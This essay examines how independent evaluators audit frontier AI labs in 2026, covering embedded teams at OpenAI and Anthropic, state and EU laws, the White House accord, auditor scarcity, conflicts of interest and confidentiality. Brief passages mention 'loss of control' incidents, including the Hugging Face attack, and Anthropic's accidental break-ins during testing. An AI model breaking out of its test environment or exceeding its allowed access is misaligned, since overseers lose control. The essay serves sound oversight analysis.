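Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside teams, and that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these objections rest on terms that OpenAI and the assessors themselves published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary action, but concludes that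 the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since employees don't usually need approval for each colleague they talk to.

The terms do let readers see some of these limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI withholds the records of one training run, for example, readers need to know this before they are reassured by an audit that found no problems.

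METR has much of the access at Anthropic that assurance level AAL-2 requires, but falls short of AAL-3, in which no part of the company is off limits. Transluce's six-week engagement is closer to AAL-1. In every case, the lab chose its evaluators and can decline to invite them back.

### What the law requires

Most of the new laws on advanced AI require companies to publish or report information rather than submit to an audit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any, so each developer decides who picks and pays them. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording makes a framework hard to violate, for example if it says the company "may consider" a pause.

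New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, centres on published safety rules and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. How much those audits reassure anyone will depend on who appoints the auditors and who reads the full reports. If the labs choose and pay the auditors, Illinois could have the same problem as Gujarat, where auditors hired by the plants they audited reported far more compliance than re-checks found.

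Two California bills dealt with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary, which raises the risk that developers would shop for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help a lab's customers check an auditor's record, but the lab would still choose its own auditor.

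In addition to internal checks, the EU's code of practice calls for qualified outside evaluators to test the models that pose the most serious risks. It allows exceptions, such as when a company has looked for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. The company chooses the evaluators and reports to the EU's AI Office, which therefore sees more than the public does.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI itself chose the assessors for its November assessments, which it says support its commitments under the accord.

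California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In a lawsuit, unlike in an audit by an invited evaluator, a court can order a company to hand over documents.

### Are there enough auditors?

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of experience to draw on, while METR's six may spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

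He is right about the company as a whole. But six people could answer narrower questions, such as whether a random sample of test environments can reach the internet, as long as their report doesn't imply that they established more than that.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in specialists, for example in biology or computer security, and take responsibility for the result. They also propose accrediting auditors so that the field can grow without lowering its standards. Auditors may be scarcer than funding. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, enough to pay for roughly 70 AAL-2 audits at the lowest cost estimate, if there were enough auditors to do them.

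### Can reviewers afford to upset a lab?

METR's *Featured Research* page says that METR accepts no compensation for this work, although companies provide access and let it use their models for free. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR's money comes from donors and public bodies. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but donors may not want to pay for routine audits of a rich industry indefinitely.

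Access is harder to replace, because a lab may not readmit a reviewer who embarrasses it. METR's work with Anthropic continued after its critical review in May, which is some evidence that a lab will tolerate criticism. But one company's tolerance is a weak safeguard, and it might end if a finding delayed an important release.

Some critics quoted by Tom's Hardware think only government regulation can solve this. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with the technology. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to supervise financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. They acknowledge that conflicts of interest have remained a problem in financial auditing since then, and they want progress on new ways of paying AI auditors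 by the end of 2026. A regulator could go further and assign the auditors itself, as Gujarat's regulator now does.

### Secrets and shared systems

Labs also worry that outsiders will leak what they see. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It also has METR's embedded team work separately from METR staff who are on other Anthropic projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes regular reviews of who can see what, and security tests and audits at least once a year.

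It is reasonable to worry that attackers could steal a lab's sensitive information through its auditors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having auditors work on secure computers at the lab reduces this risk, but it also lets the lab decide what they can take away.

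Outside partners can also create new hazards. Meta blamed an outside testing partner's misconfiguration for one of its incidents, and Anthropic's accidental break-ins followed a misunderstanding with the contractor that provided its test environment. External auditors who test dangerous models therefore need the same checks on their equipment as labs need on theirs.

### Auditing without an agreed standard

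Brundage and colleagues accept that no widely agreed and detailed criteria exist yet for auditing the most capable AI systems. Published safety frameworks don't supply them. Stelling and colleagues found many of these frameworks too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. The standard sets rules for a fair evaluation but doesn't specify how safe a model has to be.

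Auditors can still check many facts without such a standard, such as whether a lab ran the tests it reported or whether its monitoring covers all of its agents. When they judge, for example, whether a risk is "low", they can state what they mean by "low" and how likely they think they would have been to find evidence of a higher risk.
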